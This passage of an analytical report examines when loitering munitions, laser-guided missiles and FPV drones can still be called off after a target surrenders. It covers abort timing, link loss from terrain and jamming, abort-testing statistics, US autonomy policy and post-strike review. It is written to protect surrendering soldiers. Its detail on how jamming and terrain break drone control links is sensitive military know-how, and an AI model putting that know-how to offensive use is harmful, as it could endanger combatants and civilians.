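AeroVironment advertises two other features alongside the Switchblade's wave-off. "Recommit" sends the munition at the same target or another after a wave-off, and "continuous positive identification" means the operator keeps the target in view from the circling phase into the dive.

Keeping the target in view is difficult because a small drone circles with the target to its side but has to point its nose at the target to dive. In the patent, the drone may switch from a side camera to a front camera when it turns to dive. The Block 20 instead has cameras that pan from the left side to the front, and AeroVironment advertises that it can attack straight from the orbit without losing sight of the target. If this works as advertised, a soldier would stay in view during the turn into the dive, though the picture may not be sharp enough to show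 him raising his hands.

AeroVironment has described the time limit inconsistently. In a 2020 press release on the 300 and the larger, anti-armour 600, it claimed that operators could cancel an attack "within seconds of impact", but also that they could abort "at any time". The naval magazine Seapower repeated the second claim, which can't be literally true given the closing cone in the company's patent.

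Online reference pages give a more precise limit of four seconds before impact for the Switchblade 300. Parsch (2024), in *AeroVironment Switchblade*, gives only "a few seconds". The closest official basis for the four-second figure is a table of US Army requirements dated January 2022, reproduced on GlobalSecurity.org's page *Switchblade*. The table covers the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS), an Army programme for small loitering munitions, and requires that the operator be able to wave off the munition and redirect it four seconds before impact. The reproduction is missing a comparison sign in front of the 4, but whether the sign meant "at most" or "at least", a munition that meets the requirement must accept a wave-off four seconds before impact.

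Hughes, in *US Army issues new Sources Sought for an LMAMS loitering weapon system*, confirms that the Army issued such a table and had bought the Switchblade 300 for the same programme in April 2020. The table could therefore describe what the weapon already did. Reference pages credit the four-second figure to press coverage from 2015, which would make it older still. Four seconds is a documented requirement, but no source has been traced for it as a measured limit of the Switchblade 300. The figure is at least plausible, since the patent's two to three seconds of flying plus its 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for the operator total 2.5 to 4.5 seconds.

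The planner can't consider only the wave-off limit, because the operator must also recognise a person in time to use it. The same table requires that he be able to do so at 250 metres, in clear daylight and from 100 metres up. At sprint speed the munition covers that distance in 5.6 seconds. If the wave-off has to come four seconds before impact, an operator whose camera only just met the requirement would have 1.6 seconds after recognising a person to call off the strike. The video delay and his reaction time would use up all of that, and raised hands are harder to make out than a person. The Army's goal of recognition at 500 metres would leave 7.2 seconds. Fielded cameras may well exceed the minimum, and a unit can check by filming someone who raises his hands at measured distances.

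The U.S. Army has sought an abort function since at least 2013. Its *Request for Information for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Munition System (LMAMS)* from that year lists aborting, aborting and redirecting, disarming the munition, and detonating its warhead among the operator's functions. Its 2019 *Request for Information (RFI) for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS)* has the same list. Both documents also specify that the munition must need no further input once the operator has selected a target in the terminal phase.

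There is much less evidence of actual use. The Army sent Switchblades to Afghanistan from 2012. In C4ISRNET's *First, don't call them "kamikaze drones"* (2015), an Army official, Nichols, credited the wave-off with preventing civilian casualties "on more than a dozen occasions". He was comparing the Switchblade with mortars and other weapons that nobody can control after firing, and he declined to give specifics about its use. His account is good evidence that soldiers used the wave-off in combat, but it gives no success rate because he didn't report how often attempts failed. It also concerns bystanders, whom the operator may notice early as they walk into the camera's wide view, rather than a target who surrenders during the dive. The U.S. Army's *Army develops critical components for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System* likewise presents the wave-off as a way to minimise collateral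 damage.

### Shift cold

A laser-guided missile can't climb away, but it follows the reflection of the crew's laser, so they can lead it to an empty spot. American crews call this "shift cold", and it goes as follows:

1. The crew choose an empty spot near the target, ideally before release.
2. They release the missile, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target.
3. Someone sees a reason to stop and calls for the shift.
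4. The sensor operator slides the laser to the empty spot, smoothly enough for the missile's seeker to keep the reflection in view.
5. The missile turns to follow, if the spot is still within its manoeuvre cone.
6. The sensor operator holds the laser on the spot until the missile explodes there.

Switching the laser off is a poor substitute, because the missile would then come down somewhere that nobody had chosen.

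On 9 September 2015, an unmanned coalition aircraft attacked an Islamic State checkpoint outside the Syrian town of Shaddadi. The US Department of Defense, quoted by the BBC, reported that a motorcycle approached the checkpoint after the crew had released the weapon. To protect the civilians on the motorcycle, the crew steered the weapon into an empty field nearby.

This is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brochure, though the account comes from the side that made the strike and doesn't specify the weapon or how many seconds remained. Armies have more reason to publicise successful shifts than failed ones, so a single success can't show how reliable the method is. But the case shows that a crew will give up a weapon and spare a lawful target when they see a reason to. A surrender at the checkpoint would have called for the same response.

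How far the missile must be diverted depends on the warhead. If the people are safe only when it lands 100 metres away, the missile in the earlier illustration needs about 4.5 seconds to divert that far, so the operator must move the laser at least that long before impact. Bryant, the former sensor operator, put his last chance at about seven seconds before impact. Response time could account for some of the difference, but he may also have wanted a larger margin.

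### What other weapons allow

A planner comparing weapons needs to know what each one can do after the commit or release:

| After commit or release, the operator can | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and attack again | Switchblade 300 and 600, Harop, Green Dragon, Mini Harpy when guided by camera | Manufacturers' claims; for the Switchblade in Afghanistan, also an official's account |
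| Abort and attack again while the link and battery last | FPV drone with the pilot steering to the end | Follows from how the pilot flies it |
| Redirect to another target | Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles | Test flight |
| Divert once, to explode elsewhere | Laser-guided missile | Recorded combat use near Shaddadi |
| Destroy in flight | Switchblade 300 | Official's description and an Army requirement |
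| Do nothing | Fire-and-forget missile, HARM, many torpedoes, Harpy | Published descriptions |
| Unclear | Switchblade 400, FPV drones that finish the strike by themselves after lock | Descriptions leave the point open |

The Switchblade appears twice because its operator can do either. Destroying a munition in flight is a poor way to spare someone, however. Parsch notes that the Switchblade's warhead throws its blast and pellets mainly in the direction of flight. An operator who detonated it halfway down a dive could still hit the person below. Detonation makes more sense as a way to dispose of a munition that has already turned away.

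Most public information about loitering munitions comes from the companies that sell them. Watts and Bode's (2023) *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the companion to their report on 24 of these weapons, lists three for attacking radars, eight for attacking armour and 13 for attacking people. They compiled it from brochures, government factsheets, news reports and social media, and describe it as indicative because they have not observed any tests of the weapons.

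Their entries on Israeli weapons show that the ability to call off an attack varies even within one family. The original Harpy breaks off only when its target radar shuts down. The Harop is advertised as having an abort, as is its smaller relative, the Green Dragon, which can stay up for about 90 minutes. The Mini Harpy can attack radars autonomously using its radio seeker, or a human can guide it by camera, with control "up to the last moment" according to the manufacturer. Whether a commander can call it off therefore depends on the mode the crew selects.

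Taiwan's Chien Hsiang resembles the Harpy and, according to media reports cited in the catalogue, can also resume circling if a radar goes silent. A radar crew could in theory save themselves from either weapon by switching off the radar, although the weapon may stay nearby. Taiwanese officials say the Chien Hsiang can keep flying for more than 500 km in case the radar comes back on.

More recent weapons raise a different difficulty because the person holding the abort control can change in flight. The War Zone's *Tank-Busting Switchblade 400 Joins AeroVironment's Family Of Kamikaze Drones* reports that the Switchblade 400 can reach about 65 km if its first operator hands control to another one closer to the target. The second operator may never have spoken to the commander who approved the strike. That operator needs to know what the commander approved, that he may abort without asking,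 and where it is safe to send the munition. The difficulty isn't unique to one model, since the Army's 2022 requirements already included handing over control in flight.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* describes a wider trend of crews having to decide whether to engage within seconds and over contested links. AeroVironment's other Switchblades have a wave-off, so the 400 probably does too, but a buyer should get written confirmation of the last point at which a strike can be aborted.

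Armies are also buying more of the established models. AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026) covers the 600 Block 2 and the 300 Block 20. The Army is buying the 300 with an armour-piercing payload for the first time, so small units will increasingly use it against vehicles. An armoured crew takes longer to surrender than a soldier on foot because they have to climb out. An operator who sees a hatch open during a dive may have to decide whether to wave off before he knows what the crew intend.

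If an army doesn't know whether it can abort a weapon in flight, such as an FPV drone that steers itself after locking onto a target, it should plan as if it can't.

### What goes wrong

**There may be nowhere safe to send the weapon.** In a village, every spot within reach may have a house on it. At a trench, the rest of the squad may be walking out with their hands up across the open ground 30 metres away. The area the weapon can still reach also shrinks every second. Picking the spot before release solves part of the problem, but the crew should pick another if people move onto it. If no safe spot exists, the crew should know before release that they will be unable to honour a surrender afterwards. That is a reason to wait, to approach from another direction or to use a weapon that can climb away.

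An abort command sent after the last abort point can still change where the weapon lands. A munition that starts to pull up with one second left may pass over the surrendering soldier and hit the ground behind him. If nobody else is nearby, the simplest rule is to send the command however late it is, since even a few metres could save his life. But if comrades who have also surrendered are standing behind him, a late pull-up could carry the munition into them. Operators have no time to work this out during a dive, so the plan should include which side of the target is safe to miss on.

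A munition that has been waved off is still in the air, and its warhead may still be live. Under the Army's 2022 requirements, a wave-off automatically disarms the munition. Without that feature, a live warhead would circle above a man who has surrendered and the troops who come to collect him. The operator can use the munition to keep watching the man, but before its battery runs low he has to send it at another approved target, or fly it away from people and destroy it. According to Watts and Bode, the crew of the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can program it to ditch in a designated area if it can't find its target. The Army's table lists recovery for reuse as a goal but not as a minimum requirement.

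**An abort may lead straight to another attack.** The patent's drone returns to the point from which it dived so that the operator can easily find the same target again. This is useful if he broke off because a car drove past. If he broke off because the target surrendered, the original approval no longer applies, but the munition is well placed to kill the man on a second pass. A careless tap on the screen, or a new operator who doesn't know the reason for the abort, could cause that second attack. A surrender should therefore cancel the approval as well as the dive. The Switchblade may offer a way to enforce this, since AeroVironment describes an arming sequence that a human has to complete. If an abort disarms the munition, rearming it could require the commander's name and a new reason.

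**The operator may suspect a trick.** Sparrow's worry about feigned surrender applies to every abort. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender, but a man who fakes a surrender only to stay alive hasn't necessarily done any of those. How much the attacker loses to a trick depends on the weapon. A munition that can attack again loses a minute or so of battery, and the operator can send it back if the man picks up his rifle. A diverted missile can't be used again, and the aircraft may not have another.

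Suspecting that a surrender is false is therefore a weak reason to let a Switchblade continue its attack, unless the man is close enough to shoot friendly soldiers. Even then, the operator needs visible evidence, such as a hand moving towards a weapon, because other false surrenders don't show that this one is false.

### Testing an abort

An army can measure the last point at which a munition can be aborted instead of relying on the manufacturer's figure. Testers fly an inert munition at a dummy target, and a computer sends the abort command at a set time before the predicted impact so that the operator's reaction time does not affect the result. They record when the command left the console, when the munition received it, how close the munition came to the dummy, whether the warhead circuit disarmed and whether the munition returned to its holding pattern.

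They also have to define success before they start. For the person on the ground, success means that the munition passes or lands far enough away that a live warhead would not have hurt him. Whether the munition returns to its circuit is worth recording separately, because one that misses him and crashes in a field still leaves him unhurt.

The first round of tests finds roughly where the abort stops working. Suppose the testers try ten aborts at each of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 seconds before impact, and the munition succeeds in 10, 10, 10, 7 and 1 of them. The last reliable point appears to be around four seconds. But ten successes are weak evidence. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim a rate of at least *p* with 95% confidence, the testers need enough successes to make that chance 5% or less:

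**pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)**

For a rate of 95%, *n* comes to 58.4, so they need 59 successes and no failures.

| Successes in a row, no failures | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

The second round would therefore consist of 59 new aborts at four seconds. "95% confidence" here means that a munition with a true success rate below 95% would pass this test less than one time in 20. A munition that passes could still fail sometimes, and one with a true success rate of 95% would fail about 50 times in 1,000 wave-offs.

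If one of the 59 aborts fails, the testers can't discard that result, and a plan that allows one failure needs 93 trials to support the same claim. They also can't repeat the whole test until they get a run with no failures. A munition with a true abort success rate of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing each time and about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers could legitimately choose an earlier abort point, such as five seconds before impact, and run 59 new trials there, provided that they report the failure at four seconds.

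Munitions that can attack again are cheaper to test because one flight can include many dives. However, trials with the same airframe share its faults. If one munition in 20 left the factory with a poor receiver, a test with six airframes would have a 74% chance of missing the bad ones entirely. Testers should therefore use as many airframes as they can afford. For a missile that can only divert once, every trial uses up a missile, and few armies will fire 59 of them. They can simulate most of the flights and check the simulation with fewer live shots, but 20 live shots without a failure support a claim of only an 86% success rate on their own.

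The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. Fifty-nine aborts on a calm day with a full battery and a strong signal show little about whether an abort would work in a steep dive in wind at the edge of radio range. The last abort point that a commander uses should hold in bad conditions, so the trials should include the steepest permitted angle, the highest speed, a low battery and a weak link.

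The testers can then bring the operator back in, using live or recorded dives in which the target sometimes raises his hands at an unpredictable time and sometimes doesn't surrender at all. From the dives without a surrender, they can measure how often operators wave off needlessly. From the others, they can find how early a surrender has to begin for the camera, operator, link and munition together to spare the person. That time will be earlier than the munition's own last abort point, and it is the one to give the commander.

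## When the operator loses the picture or the control link

A wave-off works only if the munition receives it. Even if the operator is watching closely and his munition passed all 59 abort trials, a hill or a jammer can cut him off from it during the dive. The munition then follows instructions set before launch, so the fate of a soldier who surrenders in the last seconds can depend on what a planner chose.

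The operator can lose the picture and the control link separately. If he loses only the picture, he can still abort the strike without seeing the target, and his unit can require him to do so. If he loses only the link, he may see the soldier raise his hands and be unable to stop the strike.

### Why links fail close to the target

According to the defence news site TWZ, the biggest weakness of small human-controlled drones is that they need a continuous line-of-sight link. The operator often has to be within about 20 km, and usually much closer. A drone high in the air has a clear radio path to the operator, but terrain can block that path as the drone descends.

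The height at which this happens follows from simple geometry. Suppose the operator's antenna is *a* metres up and *D* metres from the target, and an obstacle *h* metres high stands *x* metres from the antenna. A drone above the target loses its direct path once it drops below this height:

**H = a + (h − a) × D/x**

If a soldier is 4 km from an antenna 5 metres up, with a row of 20-metre trees 100 metres in front of him, the trees block the line of sight between the antenna and the drone once the drone drops to about 20 metres. In a 60-degree dive at the Switchblade's sprint speed of 45 metres a second, that happens half a second before impact, too late for a wave-off to work. A 100-metre ridge halfway between the antenna and the soldier is much worse, because it blocks the line of sight at 195 metres, 5 seconds before impact.

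In a shallower dive, the link breaks earlier. At 45 degrees, the same ridge cuts it 6.1 seconds before impact. A munition in a shallow dive can pull out later, but behind a ridge the operator can't use that advantage because he has already lost contact.

If the jammer is near the target, jamming also gets worse as the drone approaches. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 4 km away and a jammer beside the soldier has a hundredth of the power of the operator's transmitter, the drone receives both signals at equal strength when it is 400 metres from the jammer. At 45 metres a second, that is 8.9 seconds before impact. Real links may last longer or fail sooner, but the pattern is the same. A small jammer at the target tends to cut the command channel before the picture, because the drone's receiver moves towards the jammer while the operator's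 video receiver stays 4 km away.

Units can send the signal over a hill through a second drone, a tower or a balloon. TWZ notes that this makes operations more complex and adds another point of failure, and that most small drones can't carry satellite equipment. Large drones carry it and usually fly high enough that hills don't block the signal. But their crews can't respond to what happens in the final moments before impact, because the satellite delay can be a second each way.

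If the link breaks before the last abort point, the usable-time formula counts the moment of the break as the last abort point. The soldier in the 10-second dive had 4 usable seconds when the munition could accept a wave-off until 4 seconds before impact. He has 3 behind the ridge (10 − 5 − 2) and none beside the jammer.

### Fibre-optic control and automatic lock-on

Both sides in Ukraine have looked for ways to strike through jamming, and two of these have opposite effects on a person who surrenders. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so jammers and hills don't interrupt them. The pilot can steer the drone away until it is too close to miss. The cable can snag or snap, and the pilot still has to notice the surrender, but no other control method in use on small drones lets the pilot call off a strike so late.

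A drone with automatic lock-on can finish its run after the link drops. The 500 and 1,000 metres given earlier for the Ukrainian modules are manufacturers' figures, and the distance could be much shorter in smoke or poor light. TWZ reports that the Switchblade's self-guided dive helps when the munition loses its line of sight near the ground, and makes jammers mounted on individual vehicles "relatively useless".

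The table uses the earlier case of an FPV drone covering its last 500 metres in 18 seconds at 100 km/h.

| Control method | Last moment a command can work | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable, pilot steers throughout | 1 s before impact | 15.4 s |
| Radio with lock-on, link fails 200 m out | 7.2 s before impact | 9.2 s |
| Lock-on at 500 m, no commands accepted afterwards | 18 s before impact | None |

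A radio-controlled drone without lock-on will probably miss if it loses its link 200 metres from the target, so the soldier may survive whether or not they have surrendered. Lock-on removes this protection, which jamming used to give surrendering soldiers by accident.

It is unclear how common each method is. In an undated article, TWZ wrote that a person directs the vast majority of FPV drones, loitering munitions and bomb-dropping drones that attack moving targets, and that drones choosing their own targets were in use only "to a limited degree". Lock-on falls between these two categories because a person still picks the target, and such broad descriptions don't show how many drones have it. A unit that needs to know has to check each model and software version in its own stock.

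### What to tell the munition to do

Someone has to decide in advance what the munition will do when the link fails. The main options are to continue the attack, break off and try to regain contact, fly to a safe point, or destroy itself. Miralles, in a 2023 patent from the AeroVironment family, describes one version of a drone that keeps homing and delivers its warhead without further input, and another version of the same drone that leaves the dive and climbs until it regains a line of sight to the operator.

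There is a strong military case for letting a munition continue its attack when the control link fails. If every munition broke off, a small jammer would protect everyone near it. The munition would climb, regain contact, dive again and lose contact at the same distance until its battery ran out. An enemy who learned of the rule could put a jammer on every vehicle. There is also a humanitarian argument for continuing, because the munition comes down where somebody checked the ground beforehand, whereas a drone that loses control may come down on a house.

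However, if the drone continues after the link breaks, nobody can spare a person who then surrenders. As a rough calculation, suppose the link fails 7.2 seconds before impact in 1,000 FPV attacks like the one in the table, and each drone finishes its run. At the illustrative rate of one surrender per 100 minutes, about one more person who had surrendered would be killed than if the links had worked. If hearing the drone made people twenty times as likely to surrender in the last 10 seconds, the figure would be about 20. Breaking off would avoid those deaths but interrupt up to 1,000 attacks. A commander who thinks surrender unlikely will not find that worthwhile, but the balance is very different if his own side has been broadcasting surrender appeals to the trench.

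Breaking off the attack has little downside when terrain has interrupted the picture or control link, because the munition can climb until the picture returns and the operator can look again. Miralles says the drone can also store images from the moment the link is lost and send them once contact resumes. These might show a soldier raising his hands while the operator couldn't see him. However, an FPV drone with little battery left may be unable to climb away and return, and a target who isn't surrendering gets time to hide or shoot.

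Whether jamming should count against the person under attack depends on who is doing it. A vehicle crew running their own jammer are still resisting. A soldier on foot may have no control over his squad's jammer, which may keep working after he has dropped his rifle, and the operator's own army may be jamming the same frequencies. A lost link is therefore no evidence that the soldier is still fighting.

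**Flying to a safe point.** TWZ mentions that designers can program a drone to enter a holding pattern or return to a set location after losing contact. Sending a munition that can't regain its link to a safe point takes the live warhead away from people. But the munition may be lost, people may have moved into the area, and jamming of satellite navigation may keep the munition from finding it.

A weapon that destroys itself leaves no live munition for a child or an enemy engineer to find. But a blast during the dive could still hit the person below, so self-destruction is a last resort, and only over empty ground.

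The best setting depends on when the link fails. After the last abort point, continuing takes nothing away from the person below. A rule to break off matters only for earlier failures, and a planner can set the two cases separately:

| When the link fails | Suggested setting for an attack on a person | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| While circling, before commit | Don't dive; climb or hold, then go to the safe point when the battery runs low | The approval may be many minutes old |
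| During the dive, before the last abort point | Break off and look again | A surrender could still change the outcome |
| After the last abort point | Continue | Nobody could have stopped it |

The jamming argument applies to the middle row. A commander can partly answer it by letting the first dive break off and then deciding whether to order another that will continue if the link is lost. He would first confirm, from outside the jammer's range, that the person hasn't surrendered, and accept that he will be blind for the rest of the run, which is about 9 seconds with the jammer in the earlier example. This doesn't protect someone who surrenders during those seconds, but it does require a human to accept that blind period knowingly. A commander could reserve such dives for targets that are firing on his troops.

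### What American policy requires

The US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, leaves most of this open. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms so that, if the link degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

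The clause barred a drone that had lost its link from searching for new targets, but not from finishing its attack on a man the operator had already selected. As worded, it also did not bar a circling munition from starting its dive at him after the link failed, even if the operator had selected him 20 minutes earlier.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) doesn't contain the lost-communications clause of the directive it replaced. It still sets a similar limit indirectly, because a weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. This requirement would cover a drone that began choosing its own targets whenever it lost contact, but not one that finished an approved attack.

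The clause on time is more useful to someone who surrenders. Testing, training and procedures must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition without a link can't obtain input, so it has to terminate. If a commander allows 10 minutes for an attack and the link fails after eight, the munition may continue for two more minutes and then must stop. The clause doesn't help a person who surrenders during a 10-second dive, which will fall inside almost any time limit, but it gives a commander a good reason to set a short one.

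Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, compares it with the newer version in *NOTEWORTHY*. He points out that the limit on area is new, and concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography. He also notes that the newer text has weaker wording. It asks for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, where the 2012 text required measures to "ensure" it.

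Three definitions further limit what the directive does for a person surrendering:

- The term "failure" expressly includes jamming and degraded communications, so developers must plan for both. But minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A developer could cite that sentence in favour of continuing after a lost link.
- An "unintended engagement" is an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend as targets. A soldier who surrenders during the dive is still the man they picked. His death might therefore not count as the kind of error that the directive's safeguards are meant to reduce, however plainly Article 41 protects him.
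- The directive excludes munitions that the operator guides manually, and gives wire-guided ones as an example. A fibre-optic drone steered to impact seems to fall outside it for the same reason, though the text doesn't name fibre. That does little harm, because the pilot keeps control throughout.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. No reissued text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available to planners outside the Pentagon. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking how he would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force.

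Congress has considered going further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, where lost links could be recorded. If the bill applied to lock-on drones, requiring a way to stop an attack would rule out drones that ignore commands after lock. It would help less with jamming, which can block the abort command even when the drone's abort function works. Liang judged the bill's path through the full Congress uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

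### Whether the munition could abort by itself

A munition with an onboard system that recognised surrender would not need the link, and would avoid the video delay, the operator's reaction time and the command delay. If the system took half a second to recognise the gesture, a surrender in the first 5.5 seconds of the 10-second dive would be early enough to stop the strike, compared with the first 4 seconds for an operator with a good link.

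Part of this already exists on paper. The 2023 patent, number 11,555,672, claims a drone that leaves its attack when its own processor detects a "scene change". Miralles describes how this could work:

1. The processor compares successive camera images during the dive, especially the area around the target.
2. It measures how many pixels have changed sharply in brightness over a set of frames. Alternatively, it measures how far the visual complexity of that area has changed.
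3. It compares the result with a threshold, set above the changes that ordinary flight and minor weather effects produce.
4. If the change exceeds the threshold, the drone breaks off as it would on an operator's command.

The abort is meant for moments when something has blocked the view or the tracker has fixed on the wrong thing. Miralles's example is a helicopter flying between the drone and the vehicle it is attacking. A smoke screen could also trigger the abort, as could the target moving behind cover.

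None of this recognises surrender. Suppose the software examines 10,000 pixels around a soldier and each of his arms covers 80. When he raises both, about 320 pixels change, or 3.2% of the area, because the arms leave one place and appear in another. If he takes 1.5 seconds, the change is spread over 90 frames at the 60 frames a second Miralles mentions. Smoke over half the area changes 5,000 pixels, perhaps within a few frames. During the dive, at 250 metres and 45 metres a second, everything on the ground also appears to grow by about 18% a second, so the threshold has to be set higher than the change the raised arms cause.

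The method might therefore abort a strike on a soldier who throws a smoke grenade or jumps into a ditch, but not on one who stands in the open and slowly raises his hands, even though the law protects the second soldier.

A scene-change abort still has some value to a commander who cares about surrender. When smoke hides the target, the operator can't check whether he is surrendering either, and returning the munition to its circuit allows another look. The abort also works without a link and without waiting for the operator to react. The patent describes the manoeuvre that a surrender detector would need, but it lacks a reliable signal to start it.

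No army or manufacturer appears to have published a test of a munition with an onboard surrender detector. Such a test would have to measure how often the detector misses a real surrender and how often it reports a false one. Because surrender is rare, most alarms from even a good detector would be false. At the illustrative rate, people would surrender in about 167 of 100,000 ten-second dives. A detector that caught 99% of them, and wrongly stopped 1% of the other dives, would cause about 165 correct aborts and 998 mistaken ones.

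That could still be useful, because a munition that can attack again would repeat only one dive in a hundred. Someone also has to set the threshold. TWZ writes that, with software that identifies targets, an army in a desperate war might accept a weak match to get more attacks, while one under pressure to protect the innocent might demand a strong one. With a surrender detector, an army that wanted more attacks could do the opposite and set it to react only to the most unmistakable gesture. A buyer would need to know the setting as well as the detector's best test result.

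### Whether the attacker's weapon changes who may be attacked

Detecting raised hands might not be enough if a person can be out of the fight without surrendering. Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that whether someone is hors de combat depends partly on what the attacker can do. They concentrate on the grounds in Article 41 other than surrender, such as being "in the power of" the enemy.

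Umbrello and Wood's main example is a column of Coalition tanks in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles, but no radio and no weapon that could damage a tank. Although the Iraqis haven't surrendered, Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews could reasonably regard them as out of the fight, because they are powerless to affect it. If foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the Iraqis can kill some of those soldiers and are lawful targets again. Umbrello and Wood apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper passing over an armed company isolated in the hills. The company can't harm the aircraft, so the Reaper should arguably leave it alone, unless the drone is protecting troops on the ground whom the company could attack.

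The obvious reply is that armies use artillery and air power to strike enemies who can't strike back, and the law has never treated success in doing so as a reason to stop. Umbrello and Wood attribute arguments of this kind to Maciek Zając, who made them in a debate about whether soldiers may kill a defenceless "naked soldier". They answer that a defenceless man isn't necessarily powerless, since he may be unable to protect himself from an aircraft but still able to kill other people. They concede that they have no direct answer about a military train far from the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb although nobody on it is fighting at the time.

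The reply seems stronger. The isolated company can walk out of the hills and fight the next day, and the Iraqi platoon could meet infantry an hour after the tanks leave. Whether they are powerless depends on how far ahead the attacker looks, and Article 41 does not specify how far. Umbrello and Wood themselves accept that reasonable people will disagree about the tank case. An army whose drones most infantry cannot reach would also reject a rule that made those drones useless against infantry acting alone.

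A soldier who clearly surrenders is protected whether he faces a Reaper drone or a man with a rifle. The attacker's equipment affects only what the attacker should have noticed and what he could have done about it.

Umbrello and Wood think that whether fighters are in an attacker's power depends too much on circumstances for a fixed rule in a weapon's software, and that commanders must be able to change the rules on the spot. In a city such as Mosul, their example, attackers may treat fighters as still in combat during the assault but may hold many of the same people in their power once they have taken a district. Districts can change hands daily. Umbrello and Wood don't discuss lost links, but a munition that has lost contact can't receive new rules. If it can stay airborne for hours, it may still be following the rules for the assault after the district has fallen, which is another reason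 to make it leave the area when its link fails.

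## Judging a strike that killed someone who had surrendered

Some people who surrender in the gap will die even if the link holds and the crew is careful. A commander, an investigator or a court then has to decide whether anyone did wrong. Video of the dead man with his hands up doesn't settle this, because he may have raised them too late for anyone to stop the weapon.

### Five questions for a reviewer

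A reviewer can work through these questions in order:

1. When did the surrender become visible, and to whom?
2. When did the last abort point pass?
3. Was anyone watching the target?
4. Did anyone try to abort?
5. Could the commander have used another available weapon that someone could have stopped?

A reviewer can compare the time of the surrender with the last point at which the strike could be aborted to see whether anyone could still have spared the man. If no one could, it makes no difference who was watching, and the reviewer can go straight to the choice of weapon. If the surrender was visible before the approval, the commander should not have approved the strike unless he had no way of knowing about the surrender.

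"To whom" needs care because the person who sees a surrender may not be the one who can abort the strike. The crew of an observation drone might see raised hands well before the attacking drone's camera can show them. The same problem arose with civilians in the Kabul strike, when the CIA's warning came seconds before impact.

The reviewer needs the time of the approval, the video from every drone overhead, the radio traffic and the munition's log of the commands it received, and should secure all of it before interviewing anyone.

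A reviewer also has to allow for knowing how the strike ended. In the security-camera experiment, most viewers missed the woman in the alley unless the researchers had told them to look for her. A reviewer who searches a recording for raised hands is like the viewers who had been told. Finding the hands doesn't prove that the operator should have noticed them. A fairer test is to show the recording once, at normal speed, to several operators who don't know what happened, mixed in with recordings of strikes in which nobody surrendered. If most of them spot the surrender, it probably meets Article 41's "should be recognized" standard.

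### Two versions of the same dive

In the treeline case, suppose the approval and the commit both come at second 0 and the munition hits at second 10. As in the earlier calculation of usable time, the munition needs 4 seconds to pull out, the signal takes a quarter of a second each way, and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice and decide.

| Event | Hands raised at 3 s | Hands raised at 7 s |
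|---|---|---|
| The operator's screen shows the hands | 3.25 s | 7.25 s |
| A watching operator sends the wave-off | 4.75 s | 8.75 s |
| The munition receives it | 5 s | 9 s |
| Last abort point | 6 s | 6 s |
| Impact | 10 s | 10 s |
| Could a watching operator have spared him? | Yes, with 1 s to spare | No |

The soldier dies at the same moment in both versions, with his hands up. If he raised them at 7 seconds, nobody did anything wrong during the dive. Even if the operator had reacted instantly, his command would have reached the munition at 7.5 seconds, 1.5 seconds too late. He should still send it, in case a late pull-up carries the munition past the soldier, but a reviewer can't blame the death on his failure to send it.

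If the soldier raised his hands at 3 seconds, the death was avoidable, and the reviewer has to find out why nobody avoided it. There are several possibilities, and they lead to very different verdicts:

- The operator sent the wave-off in time, but the munition didn't respond. He did his job, and the reviewer should look at the link and the abort tests.
- His commander had told him to start preparing the next munition as soon as he committed this one. He never saw the hands, and the fault lies mainly with the order.
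- He was watching but took longer than 2.5 seconds to react, so the command arrived after the last abort point. That is slow, but people are sometimes slow.
- He recognised the surrender, had time to stop the munition and let it hit. This is the only version that looks like a war crime.

The margin of one second is small compared with the likely errors. If the munition needed 5 seconds to pull out, the margin would vanish. The choice of clock can also cause errors. A recording made at the operator's console shows the hands at 3.25 seconds because of the video delay, while one made on board the drone shows them at 3. Confusing the two causes an error of only a quarter of a second here, but with a satellite link the error could be a second or more, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the death was unavoidable.

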